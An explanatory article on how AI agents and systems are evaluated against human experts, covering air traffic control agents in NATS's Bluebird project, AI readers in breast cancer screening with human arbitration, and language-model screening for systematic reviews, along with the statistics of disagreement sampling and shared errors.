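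NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes a project with more than 40 experts from the air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. One motive is growing traffic. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) explains that hiring more controllers may not be enough, because each sector, or block of airspace, normally has one controller in charge at a time. Using more controllers could therefore require a major redesign of the airspace.

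Two agents took the exam, Hawk and Falcon, and neither is a language model. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for safe, efficient flight paths that take aircraft to where they need to leave the sector.

### One airspace for people and agents

Both agents work in a simulation of the airspace above about 19,500 feet that NATS controls from its London Area Control Centre. It combines recorded or live traffic with a model of how aircraft fly, as Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. The records cover more than 20 million flights since 2016.

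In most respects, the simulation gives people and agents the same interface. Both choose from the same instructions, such as flying to a waypoint, turning to a heading, climbing to a level, changing speed or contacting the next sector. Controllers use a radar display and a panel modelled on those in live operations, while agents exchange data with the software directly. Both can act in the same simulation at once, and a controller can take over individual aircraft from an agent. A simulated pilot carries out each instruction after a realistic delay. Agents receive a wind forecast but no data on the actual wind that moves the aircraft.

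In early trials, an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while controllers handled the layer above. Karp and Iannotta report in Aerospace America that the controllers then commented on the agent's work and that the Turing Institute found the results promising. But the controllers and the agent directed different aircraft, so these trials had no matched cases.

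NATS has since used the same technology to test people. NATS (2026) reports that it used a platform developed from Bluebird to help assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

### An exam from the training college

New controllers at NATS start with a five-month course. They practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take exam exercises they have not seen before. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course for agents over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors.

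The college grades trainees on six competencies, and the agents' exam covers four of them:

- Safety means keeping aircraft apart by methods that still work if something goes wrong.
- Controlling means giving effective instructions that suit the aircraft and the sector.
- Planning means foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them.
- Coordination means handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level.

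The exam leaves out communication and human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes. Agents also don't have to do some of the work that takes up a trainee's time.

| | Trainee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Speaks to one pilot at a time and checks the reply | Sends text commands, several at once if needed |
| Flight records | Updates paper strips | Software updates them |
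| Agreements with other sectors | Has to make and keep them | Has to keep agreements already in place |
| Wind | Part of the exercise | Can be switched off |

A trainee can talk to only one pilot at a time, so the radio limits how fast people can work. Passing this exam would show that an agent can direct simulated aircraft, but not that it could take over a trainee's position.

Agents did have to work in real time. In an interview for *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by the air navigation trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could respond quickly enough. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blamed processing power, not the agent's method. That distinction is useful to its developers, but the failure still counts because a human controller who needs more time to think can't pause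 the traffic either.

Each agent worked through three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded every competency on a four-step scale from "Not Achieved" to "Fully Achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor looks for repeated errors or poor technique, and a small isolated mistake is unlikely to fail a candidate. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory mark in every competency.

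### Scoring trainees and agents together

Instructors who have only graded people may not know how to judge an agent. To test this, Carvell and colleagues replayed recordings of trainees in the simulated airspace and mixed them with runs by agents. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 scenarios, which lasted about half an hour.

The researchers compared the order in which different instructors ranked the runs. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two instructors produce the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average across pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two figures are nearly the same evidence, because with $m$ instructors who all rate every run and an average correlation $\bar{r}$,

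$$W = \frac{1 + (m-1)\bar{r}}{m}$$

For seven instructors and a correlation of 0.59, this gives a W of 0.65. Seven instructors who scored at random would still get a W of about 0.14, so 0.64 looks slightly better than it is. Carvell and colleagues also shuffled the scores many times, and the real agreement was far higher than in any of the shuffles.

A correlation of 0.59 means instructors broadly agree on which runs are better but often rank individual runs differently. A single instructor's grade is therefore not very reliable, which is a good reason to have three reports and a separate assessor.

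The instructors scored agents about as consistently as they scored trainees. If they had agreed only about the trainees, the agents' grades would have meant little. But consistent scores can still be unfair. If all seven instructors took one grade off any run that looked unlike what the college teaches, they would agree with each other and still be biased against agents. This bias would probably affect Falcon more than Hawk, because Falcon's efficient routes looked less like taught technique. An organiser could check for it by showing the same run to two groups of instructors, telling one group that a trainee had produced it and the other that an agent had.

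The mixed scoring could also provide a human baseline, but Carvell and colleagues published the agents' exam grades without trainees' grades for comparison. The agents therefore had to meet the standard expected of trainees, which is mostly full marks. Readers can't tell how many trainees would have met it under the same instructors. Google's study of supervised clinicians avoided this problem because the same supervisors also reviewed people's work.

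### Separated but not safe

The agents first took the exam in January 2025. Hawk took it again in August, after its developers had revised the agent in response to the reports.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The developers learned from the reports what to fix. In January, the assessor noted three cases in which Hawk's aircraft left the sector at the wrong level. In August, every aircraft reached its required level, and Hawk also detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. However, both rounds seem to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to them. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the college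 has 12 versions of the assessment, enough to give a revised agent a new one.

The Safety grade reflected more than whether the aircraft stayed apart. The rules require at least 5 nautical miles between aircraft horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Falcon never broke this rule, but the assessor found several situations in which it had not ensured safety. In a comment on Hawk, the assessor also confirmed that separation held throughout, but listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Carvell and colleagues quote this comment without saying which round it comes from.

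Ensuring separation means the aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A trainee learns to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. If the radio then fails, the climbing aircraft levels off and the two stay separated. An agent might instead calculate that the two will pass 8 miles apart and clear the whole climb at once. It may well be right, but the plan depends on the wind, the rate of climb and how quickly the pilot reacts.

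The exam is also too short to judge safety by results. If breaches occur at random at a constant rate, 90 minutes without one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as two an hour, which would be unacceptable with real traffic. An instructor who judges technique can find seven faults in a run of exercises in which nothing went wrong. A company that counted only visible failures would have given both agents full marks for safety.

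This kind of scoring depends on the instructors' idea of good technique, so it might penalise a safe but unfamiliar method. Part of the check can be automated. Keane and colleagues describe a measure of "technical safety" that adds wide margins of uncertainty to each aircraft's predicted path and checks whether separation would hold without further instructions.

Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, makes a similar check before it acts. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard is designed to simulate each plan with different winds, pilots who respond slowly and 15 minutes of lost communication, and to reject any plan that fails. This addresses the fault the assessor found in Hawk and Falcon, but so far Mallard has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios.

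### How shadow mode works

Shadow mode is best known from driving. Tesla popularised the term in 2016, when it began fitting cars with hardware for self-driving software that could run in the background while a person drove. Tesla could then compare what the software would have done with what the driver did. If the software would have braked for a shadow on the road but the driver carried on safely, Tesla had found a false alarm without putting anyone at risk.

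The planned Bluebird trial has the same structure:

1. NATS copies live data on aircraft and their flight plans from its operations room to the researchers. The link carries data in one direction only, so nothing the agent does can reach the live system.
2. The agent gives instructions to digital copies of the aircraft in one sector.
3. Controllers work as usual, and pilots hear only them.
4. The researchers compare the agent's performance with the controllers'.

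One benefit of a shadow trial is that the human baseline is normal practice. The physicians in Microsoft's test had to work without references or colleagues, but controllers in a shadow trial would keep their usual tools and often have a second controller to help them plan. The agent also can't influence their decisions, because they never see its output.

A shadow trial also tests the data feed, which an exam with prepared exercises can't do. Live data may arrive late or with gaps. Keane and colleagues recommend monitoring the feed for delays and checking it against the historical record of the same period.

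The trial could also show where the agent is weak before it advises anyone. One controller told the researcher whose article appeared in Stuff that staff were nervous about an earlier conflict-warning system, but came to trust it once they learned the few situations in which it was wrong. An expert could judge the disagreements from a shadow trial to produce a list of such situations for the agent.

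Controllers have some information that the agent lacks, because they talk to pilots, who may ask for something that appears nowhere in the agent's data. If a pilot asks to descend because of turbulence and the controller agrees, it will look to anyone comparing the logs as if the agent missed a necessary descent. A reviewer would need the radio recording to tell this apart from a real error.

### After the first different instruction

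Shadow mode suits a series of separate decisions. If a clerk approves a refund that the agent would have refused, the next customer's request is the same either way, so the clerk and the agent can be compared on every request, however often they disagreed before. The human's decision can still hide the outcome. When a court detains a defendant, for example, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

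In air traffic control, one disagreement can change all the cases after it. Suppose aircraft A and B are at the same level on crossing tracks:

1. At 10:00, the controller and the agent see the same traffic. The controller turns A to pass behind B. The agent leaves A alone and has B climb 1,000 feet.
2. At 10:02, the real A is off its original track and the real B is still at its old level. In the agent's version, A is on track and B is higher.
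3. At 10:05, aircraft C arrives at B's new level. The agent has a conflict to solve, and the controller doesn't.

Nobody can compare their decisions about C, because only one of them has a decision to make. The radar doesn't show where B would have been if it had climbed, so a simulator has to work that out.

This happens quickly even when the two usually agree. If the agent matches the controller on each instruction with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that they are still dealing with the same traffic after $n$ instructions is

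$$p^n$$

If an agent has a 95% chance of matching the controller on each instruction, the chance that it matches all of the first 20 is 36%. Exact agreement is probably much rarer than 95%, because each instruction has many possible variations. Headings in steps of 5 degrees give 72 directions, Kent and colleagues count 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, and the same instruction can come a minute earlier or later. Many different instructions are equally safe, so we would learn little about the agent from a low agreement rate.

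The organiser could reset the agent's view to the real traffic after every instruction. The agent and the controller then face the same traffic at each decision, and the simulator hardly affects the comparison. But the agent can never carry out a plan. If it tells aircraft B to climb and the real B stays level, it may keep repeating the instruction, and one disagreement will be counted many times. It also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, because the controller keeps the traffic in order.

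The Bluebird simulation can instead let the agent's decisions take effect. Pepper and colleagues explain that an aircraft becomes simulated when it enters the agent's sector and stays simulated until it leaves the airspace. Other aircraft continue to follow the recorded or live data. The agent can then complete its plans and must deal with the results, but the comparison depends on the simulator. The aircraft that aren't simulated also can't respond to anything the agent does. If the agent sends an aircraft into the next sector late, a real controller there might make room for it, but the replayed traffic would continue as before.

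A compromise is to let the agent run for, say, ten minutes, score the result, and restart from the real traffic. Shorter periods keep the simulator's errors small but allow less planning, which would favor an agent with a short planning horizon. Results for several period lengths would therefore be worth reporting.

The instructions soon stop being comparable, so the researchers need to compare results. Keane and colleagues propose to measure breaches of separation, technical safety, whether aircraft leave the sector at the agreed place and level, time spent outside the sector without permission, and estimated fuel use. They would expect an agent never to breach separation and to match experienced controllers on the other measures. Comparing results avoids treating the controller's choice as the correct answer, but the controller's results come from real flights and the agent's from simulated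 ones.

### How far off the simulator is

The researchers have tested the simulator against two different things, with very different results.

| Compared with | What they measured | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The college's simulator, three exam exercises | Horizontal position | 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles |
| | Altitude | 10 to 37 feet |
| Real Boeing 737-800s in descent, one week in July 2019 | Airspeed | 16.8 knots |
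| | Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute |

Simulator error probably had little effect on the exam results. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 miles or 500 feet, half the required separation, were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. Fewer than 8% of aircraft in any exercise exceeded these limits, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand. The simulator could be this accurate because the college's aircraft are also simulated, and the researchers could read the code that simulates them.

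Real aircraft are much harder to predict, because their weight and the habits of their pilots are unknown. An error of 566 feet per minute that persisted in one direction would add up to more than the 1,000-foot separation standard in under two minutes. Errors often change direction and partly cancel out, so the typical drift is likely to be slower. Descents are the hardest phase of flight to model, and the simulator still did better than the industry's standard model, whose error in the same test was 1,009 feet per minute. But an error of 566 feet per minute could make the simulator show a conflict that the agent would not have had with real aircraft, or miss one that it would have had.

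The simulator can also generate a range of possible flights instead of one prediction. Pepper and colleagues compared how long real and simulated 737-800s took to finish their descent. They sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest, paired them, and found an average difference of about 32 seconds. An organiser could therefore run the agent's instructions many times with different aircraft behaviour and report how often separation failed, which is more informative than a single run that happened to go well.

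These tests may overstate how well the simulator would perform in a live trial. The week in July 2019 falls within the months that supplied the model's training data, and traffic may have changed since. Keane and colleagues also plan to measure accuracy over short intervals, either six seconds or the time from one instruction to the next, and to return the simulated aircraft to its real position after each, because predictions of real flights become less accurate over time. This correction isn't possible in a shadow trial once the simulated aircraft has followed a different instruction from the real one.

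The organiser can make the comparison fairer by also applying the controller's logged instructions to simulated aircraft, so that a general simulator error, such as descents that are too fast, would affect both results. The error would not cancel out completely, because the agent can see how the simulated aircraft behave and correct them, while the controller was responding to the real ones. If a simulated aircraft descends too slowly, the logged instructions can't adapt, and the controller will look worse than they were. The organiser could measure this handicap by comparing the simulated results of the controller's instructions with the real flights.

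### Whether the live trial has happened

Karp and Iannotta reported that the project planned the live trial for 2026, and Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* gives 2026 as the project's final year. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live data and was still developing the software to use it. They expected the trial to be the first of its kind in the world.

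It is unclear whether the trial has taken place. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), an update from March, describes the project's awards and aims but doesn't mention a live trial. The August article in Stuff, by a researcher on the project, doesn't mention one either, and describes agents that recommend instructions to controllers as a future possibility. The published evidence about Bluebird's agents therefore still comes from the exam and other simulations.

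NATS might later show the agent's recommendations to a controller, who would decide whether to pass them on. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* examines this hypothetically and warns that controllers who mainly monitor an agent may lose track of the traffic. The comparison would also lack independent human decisions, because the log would show only whether the controller accepted the agent's advice. To maintain a human baseline, NATS would have to keep the recommendations hidden in some sectors or on some shifts.

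## Breast screening, where disagreements go to a third reader

In breast screening, unlike air traffic control, one decision doesn't affect the next case. Two readers look at the same mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breasts, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another reader or a panel decides. Several screening programmes have tried using an AI system as one of the readers.

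These systems take a mammogram and return a verdict, usually with boxes around suspicious areas. They don't act as agents, since they can't order a scan or question the patient. They are useful for comparing people and agents because a biopsy or a later cancer shows which reader was right, so nobody has to assume the human was.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

The UK programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. According to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, two people read each mammogram separately, although the second may know the first's opinion. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five UK services, and in four of them the second reader knew the first's opinion. Agreement between two such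 readers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

Arbitration rules also vary. Some UK centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every case that one or both readers would recall. In Germany, a case goes to a consensus conference if either reader finds it suspicious. The conference includes both readers and a head radiologist.

A cancer may be found at a screening appointment, between appointments when it causes symptoms (an interval cancer), or at the next appointment (a next-round cancer), which in the UK is about three years later. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, long enough to count all three kinds.

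### AI as one of the readers

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people arbitrate between a human reader and an AI. They used the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, mostly from 2016, with the same 39 months of follow-up. One arm used the original decisions of two human readers, and in the other Google's AI replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arms. They saw the earlier readers' opinions and any mammograms from the previous round.

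*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that kept both human readers and added an AI as a third. The human readers did not see the AI's result until the consensus conference.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran an AI in the background of normal screening in Aberdeen. If the AI would have recalled a woman whom double reading had passed, people looked at her case again.

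*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Here the AI supported the human readers by marking some cases as normal in advance and showing an alert if a radiologist judged a case normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI, and some used it mainly for cases already marked normal, so the researchers had to adjust the results statistically.

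| | Role of the AI | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | Recall rate, without and with AI | Share of cases sent to arbitration, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Replaces the second reader | 7.6, 7.8 | 4.2%, 3.9% | 7.6%, 11.6% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Third reader | 6.8, 7.5 | 4.5%, 5.5% | 9.1%, 14.7% |
| de Vries and colleagues | Extra check after double reading | 9.7, 10.7 | 4.5%, 5.0% | 12.4% of cases added |
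| Eisemann and colleagues | Supports the human readers | 5.7, 6.7 | 3.8%, 3.7% | 11.1%, 11.3% |

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each case, and it marked suspicious areas for them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis in which recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

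*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence for the whole workflow, but weaker evidence of how a person and an AI compare case by case, because the radiologists saw the AI's output.

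Using AI as an independent reader increased the number of arbitrated cases by 53% in the London study and by 61% in Lehnen and colleagues' study. The increase varied with the local arbitration rule, from 22% at the London centre that arbitrates every recall to 142% at the one that arbitrates only disagreements. The London workflow still saved about 40% of reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

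The AI's threshold also affects the number of disagreements. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system in shadow mode at 12 sites, they began with thresholds based on mammograms from about 2016. At one of the two services, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. Raising the threshold lowered the AI's rate to 6.7%. An organisation that plans to send disagreements to reviewers should therefore measure how often they occur on current cases before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

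### Correct readings that arbitrators overruled

In London, at least one reader flagged 55.7% of all cancers before arbitration when both readers were human, and 65.4% when one was the AI. After arbitration, the figures were 48.0% and 49.2%. Arbitration removed most of the gain from the AI, nearly all of which was in interval and next-round cancers.

| 371 interval and next-round cancers | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after arbitration |
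|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 51 | 21 |
| Human reader and AI | 124 | 31 |

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Of these, 13 were for cancers that the original screening had found, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for next-round cancers. They also overruled 2,307 of 3,124 false recalls (74%), which spared many healthy women further tests.

The AI had flagged about 105 of the interval and next-round cancers, so the arbitrators overruled roughly three-quarters of these early warnings, about the same share as for its false alarms. When the original screening had found the cancer, they overruled the AI only about 4% of the time.

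Some of these decisions were reasonable given what was on the screen. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these and only the cancer in 24. The arbitrators could also compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and an area that hasn't changed in three years usually looks harmless.

But arbitrators may also hold an AI to a higher standard than they hold a human colleague. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports on a Swedish study of 54,991 women in which two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram.

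| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |

The panel recalled a third as many of the AI's cases and found twice as many cancers among them. We would expect this if the panel demanded stronger signs of cancer when only the AI had flagged the case. The researchers also offer a more innocent explanation, that the AI may have picked out subtler signs. These figures don't show how many cancers were among the 1,800 AI cases that the panel dismissed.

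In Aberdeen, people reviewed 1,345 cases that only the AI had flagged. They recalled 55 women, and 11 had cancer, including four whom ordinary arbitration had already cleared. Reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but de Vries and colleagues will need the three-year follow-up to find out what the reviewers missed. Radiologists saw 2,233 of the German alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues also don't yet know how many of the other 1,156 the radiologists were right to reject.

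An arbitrator's verdict is therefore a poor reference standard for the AI. If Warren and colleagues had used it that way, they would have counted the 93 correct recalls as errors. Adjudication can also correct a reference standard. For example, when AI screens studies for medical reviews, researchers score it against human decisions, which adjudication can overturn.

### Choosing cases by disagreement

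Arbitration is a form of disagreement sampling, which means choosing cases for review because two decision-makers disagreed on them. It finds errors efficiently because one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, while most cases they agree on contain no error.

Machine learning has used the same idea since 1992, when *Query by committee*, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, proposed it as a way to learn from fewer labelled examples. The algorithm trains several models, the committee, on the same data. It then obtains the correct answer for the case on which the models disagree most, adds that case and its answer to the data, and repeats.

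In one of their test problems, a high-low game, the learner has to find a hidden cut-off. Suppose the answers so far show that it is between 40 and 60, and one model guesses 45 while another guesses 55. Both place 80 above the cut-off, so asking about 80 would add no information. They disagree about 50, and the answer there rules out half of the remaining range.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, analysed a committee of two, the closest match to a person and an agent. They proved that if each query is guaranteed to yield at least a minimum amount of information on average, the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of queries.

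In the high-low game, both models fit all the correct answers so far and the true cut-off lies in the range that remains, so when they agree about 80, they are right. A person and an agent can agree and still be wrong, because both may have learned the same mistake. Query by committee also has a different purpose, which is to pick the cases a model will learn most from. Those cases are a biased sample for measuring how often the model is wrong.

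### Estimating the errors that nobody disputes

Medical statisticians met this problem in tests for disease. When a new test and an imperfect older one disagree, one practice is to settle only those cases with a better test, which is known as discrepant resolution. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, call it the traditional solution. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gave special attention to the method's problems. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reports that, in an earlier draft, the agency considered the method inadequate on its own for estimating the value of a new test.

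Reviewing disagreements can show that the new test was not wrong, but it never finds errors that the test and its comparator share, so a random sample of the cases where they agree needs review too.

Suppose a person and an agent each decide the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases and disagree on 600. A reviewer who makes no mistakes checks all 600 and finds that the agent was wrong in 220. If the company checks only these disagreements, it will report an agent error rate of 2.2%.

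The company also draws 470 of the 9,400 agreed cases at random, one in 20. The reviewer finds 3 in which the person and the agent made the same error. Each of these stands for 20 agreed cases, so the estimate is 60 shared errors in all. In general, with $d$ agent errors among the disputed cases and $k$ shared errors in a sample of $n$ out of $N$ agreed cases, the estimated number of agent errors is

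$$\hat{E} = d + \frac{N}{n}k = 220 + \frac{9400}{470} \times 3 = 280$$

The agent's estimated error rate is therefore 2.8%, not 2.2%. The person was wrong in the other 380 disputes and the same 60 agreed cases, an error rate of 4.4%. These figures fit the earlier rule for disagreements, since 440 + 280 − 2 × 60 = 600.

The estimate of 60 is rough because it depends on only three errors. With $p = 3/470$, its standard error is

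$$N\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 34$$

A binomial interval suits such small counts better than the usual method of adding and subtracting two standard errors, which would give a lower limit below zero. The binomial interval runs from about 12 to 174 shared errors, which puts the agent's error rate between 2.3% and 3.9%. Even if the reviewer had found no errors in the sample, there could still be as many as about 60 in the 9,400 cases, at 95% confidence.

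In the London study, the first reader and the AI both passed roughly 39,800 women, and 250 of them were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. That rate of shared errors, 6.3 per 1,000, is almost the same as the 6.4 per 1,000 in the example. The 250 cases were more than a third of all the cancers in the study. No arbitrator would have seen them, and the researchers know about them only because they also followed up the cases where the first reader and the AI agreed.

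### How to divide the reviews

How a company should divide its reviews between disputed and agreed cases depends on whether it wants to correct errors or measure them. In the example, 37% of disputed cases contain an agent error, compared with 0.6% of agreed cases. A reviewer trying to catch errors before they do harm should therefore start with the disputed cases.

For measurement, the agreed cases deserve more of the effort. A standard result in survey statistics, Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of reviews in proportion to

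$$N_g\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the group and $p_g$ its error rate. This comes to about 289 for the disputed cases and 749 for the agreed ones. Out of the same 1,070 reviews, about 300 should then go to disputed cases and 770 to agreed ones. The standard error would fall from 34 to about 28, but the company would leave 300 disputes unsettled, with about 110 agent errors among them. Most companies would probably prefer to settle all the disputes and accept a slightly less precise estimate.

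If all disputes get a review, the remaining choice is how many agreed cases to also review. The table assumes that the true number of shared errors is 60.

| Agreed cases reviewed | Shared errors the reviewer would expect to find | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 74 |
| 470 | 3 | 34 |
| 1,600 | 10 | 17 |
| 4,700 | 30 | 8 |

A sample of 100 is too small to be much use, since it would probably contain at most one shared error. A company with a small budget could combine samples from several months, provided that neither the agent nor the mix of cases changes much.

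A programme could also review a larger share of the cases where errors are more likely. Lehnen and colleagues list 13 cancers that the AI missed and people found. The AI had scored 8 of them 9 out of 10, just under the cut-off for suspicion. Cancers that both the AI and people missed may cluster near the cut-off too. The programme could review, say, one in 5 agreed cases with a score of 9 and one in 50 of the rest. It would then count each error in the first group as 5 and each in the second as 50, so that reviewing more high scores would not distort the total. The low scores still need some reviews, because two of the 13 missed cancers had a score of only 2.

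Reviewers should get the disputed and agreed cases mixed together, without the earlier verdicts. Someone who knows that two readers have already passed a case may give it only a quick look and miss the shared errors the sample was meant to find.

### When only recalled women have a biopsy

A screening programme biopsies some of the women it recalls, but it can't biopsy a random sample of women with normal mammograms. If nobody flags a cancer, the decision not to recall the woman counts as correct until the cancer causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening.

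The German study with the third reader could not count cancers that all three readers missed, which inflates its accuracy figures. It found 115 cancers, of which 92 were flagged by both the people and the AI, 13 by the people alone and 10 by the AI alone. By this count, the people caught 91.3% of cancers, the AI caught 88.7%, and the three readers together caught 100% by definition.

We can't reliably estimate how many cancers everyone missed from the other three numbers, because cancers that are hard for people to see are often hard for an AI too. If the people and the AI missed cancers independently, the number would be about 13 × 10 / 92, or between one and two. Lehnen and colleagues cite an estimate that the German programme detects about 70% to 72% of cancers. If that held for their readers, the 105 cancers that the people found would imply about 148 in total, and all three readers would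 have missed 33 of them. The AI's sensitivity would then be about 69%.

Kelly and colleagues measured the size of this effect for Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women. The system's sensitivity was 91.3% when only cancers found at that screening counted, and 54.1% when interval and next-round cancers counted as well. Published figures differ in which cancers they count. Of six studies that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* compares on this point, two counted only screen-detected cancers and four also counted interval cancers from 12 or 24 months of follow-up, so their sensitivities are not comparable.

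Comparisons based on old records are biased in favour of the human readers, because their decisions determined who had a biopsy. In the London study, the human readers had flagged 100% of screen-detected cancers before arbitration, since a cancer belongs in that group only if one of them flagged it. If only the AI flagged a woman, nobody investigated, so a correct flag counts as a false alarm unless her cancer appears during follow-up. Because they had follow-up data, Kelly and colleagues could credit the AI with flagging a quarter of the interval cancers, although it had marked the exact location in only 58% of those.

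Long follow-up has the opposite problem. A tumour that appears after three years may have been too small to see on the original mammogram, or may not have existed, but under the 39-month standard it still counts as a miss for every reader. The 54.1% therefore understates how well the AI reads what is in the image, while the 91.3% overstates it.

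## Screening studies for medical reviews, where human decisions served as the reference

A systematic review gathers every study on a medical question and combines the results. A database search often returns thousands of papers, and reviewers include or exclude each one by written criteria. They first read only titles and abstracts, then the full text of the papers that remain. Ideally two people screen each paper independently and settle their differences. A research team can give a language model the same criteria and papers, then compare its decision with the human one on each paper.

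Researchers usually score the model against the decisions of earlier human reviewers, who also made mistakes. They do this because no later event reveals that a review wrongly left out a paper, whereas in breast screening a biopsy or a later cancer can show which reader was right.

### The otto-SR study

Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested otto-SR, a workflow that combines several language models. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers to plain text, GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full texts, and o3-mini-high extracts the data. Newer models have long surpassed all three.

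The study compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers who followed the usual two-person procedure. The screening test used 32,357 papers from five published reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points from 495 studies.

| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible papers included (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible papers excluded (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

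If a search returns 5,000 papers and 50 are eligible, then at these rates people would miss about nine eligible papers and otto-SR would miss about two. But otto-SR would let through about 104 ineligible papers, compared with about 94 for people.

According to a later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the researchers scored screening against the decisions the original reviewers made after reading the full texts. For data extraction, they first had blinded adjudicators check the original reviewers' data, so the 93.1% for extraction was measured against a better reference than the 96.7% for screening.

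The 81.7% therefore means that the people in the test included that share of the papers the original teams had included. The original teams may have included some of the rest by mistake, and others because of an understanding of the topic that they never wrote into their criteria. A model may also have seen a published review in training, with its list of included studies, and could then score well without being good at screening. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) recommends designing tests to guard against such leakage.

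### Twelve reviews run again

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews. Otto-SR processed 146,276 papers in two days, which the researchers equate to 12 years of human work. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* notes that this figure assumes one year per review.

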